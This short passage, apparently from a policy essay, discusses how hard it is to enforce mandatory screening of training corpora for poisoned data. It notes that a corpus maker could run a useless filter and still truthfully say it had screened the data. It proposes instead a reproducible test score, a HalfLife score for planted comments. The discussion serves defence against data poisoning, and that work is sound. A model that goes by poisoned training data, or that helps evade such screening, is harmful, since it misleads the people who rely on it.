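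Compulsory screening for poison would be much harder to enforce. A corpus maker could run a useless filter and truthfully report that it had screened the data, just as some firms sign their software only to meet a requirement. A host could instead require a test result that outsiders can reproduce, such as a HalfLife score for planted comments. A corpus maker would have to improve its filters to get a low score, though a low score wouldn't prove that the corpus was clean.
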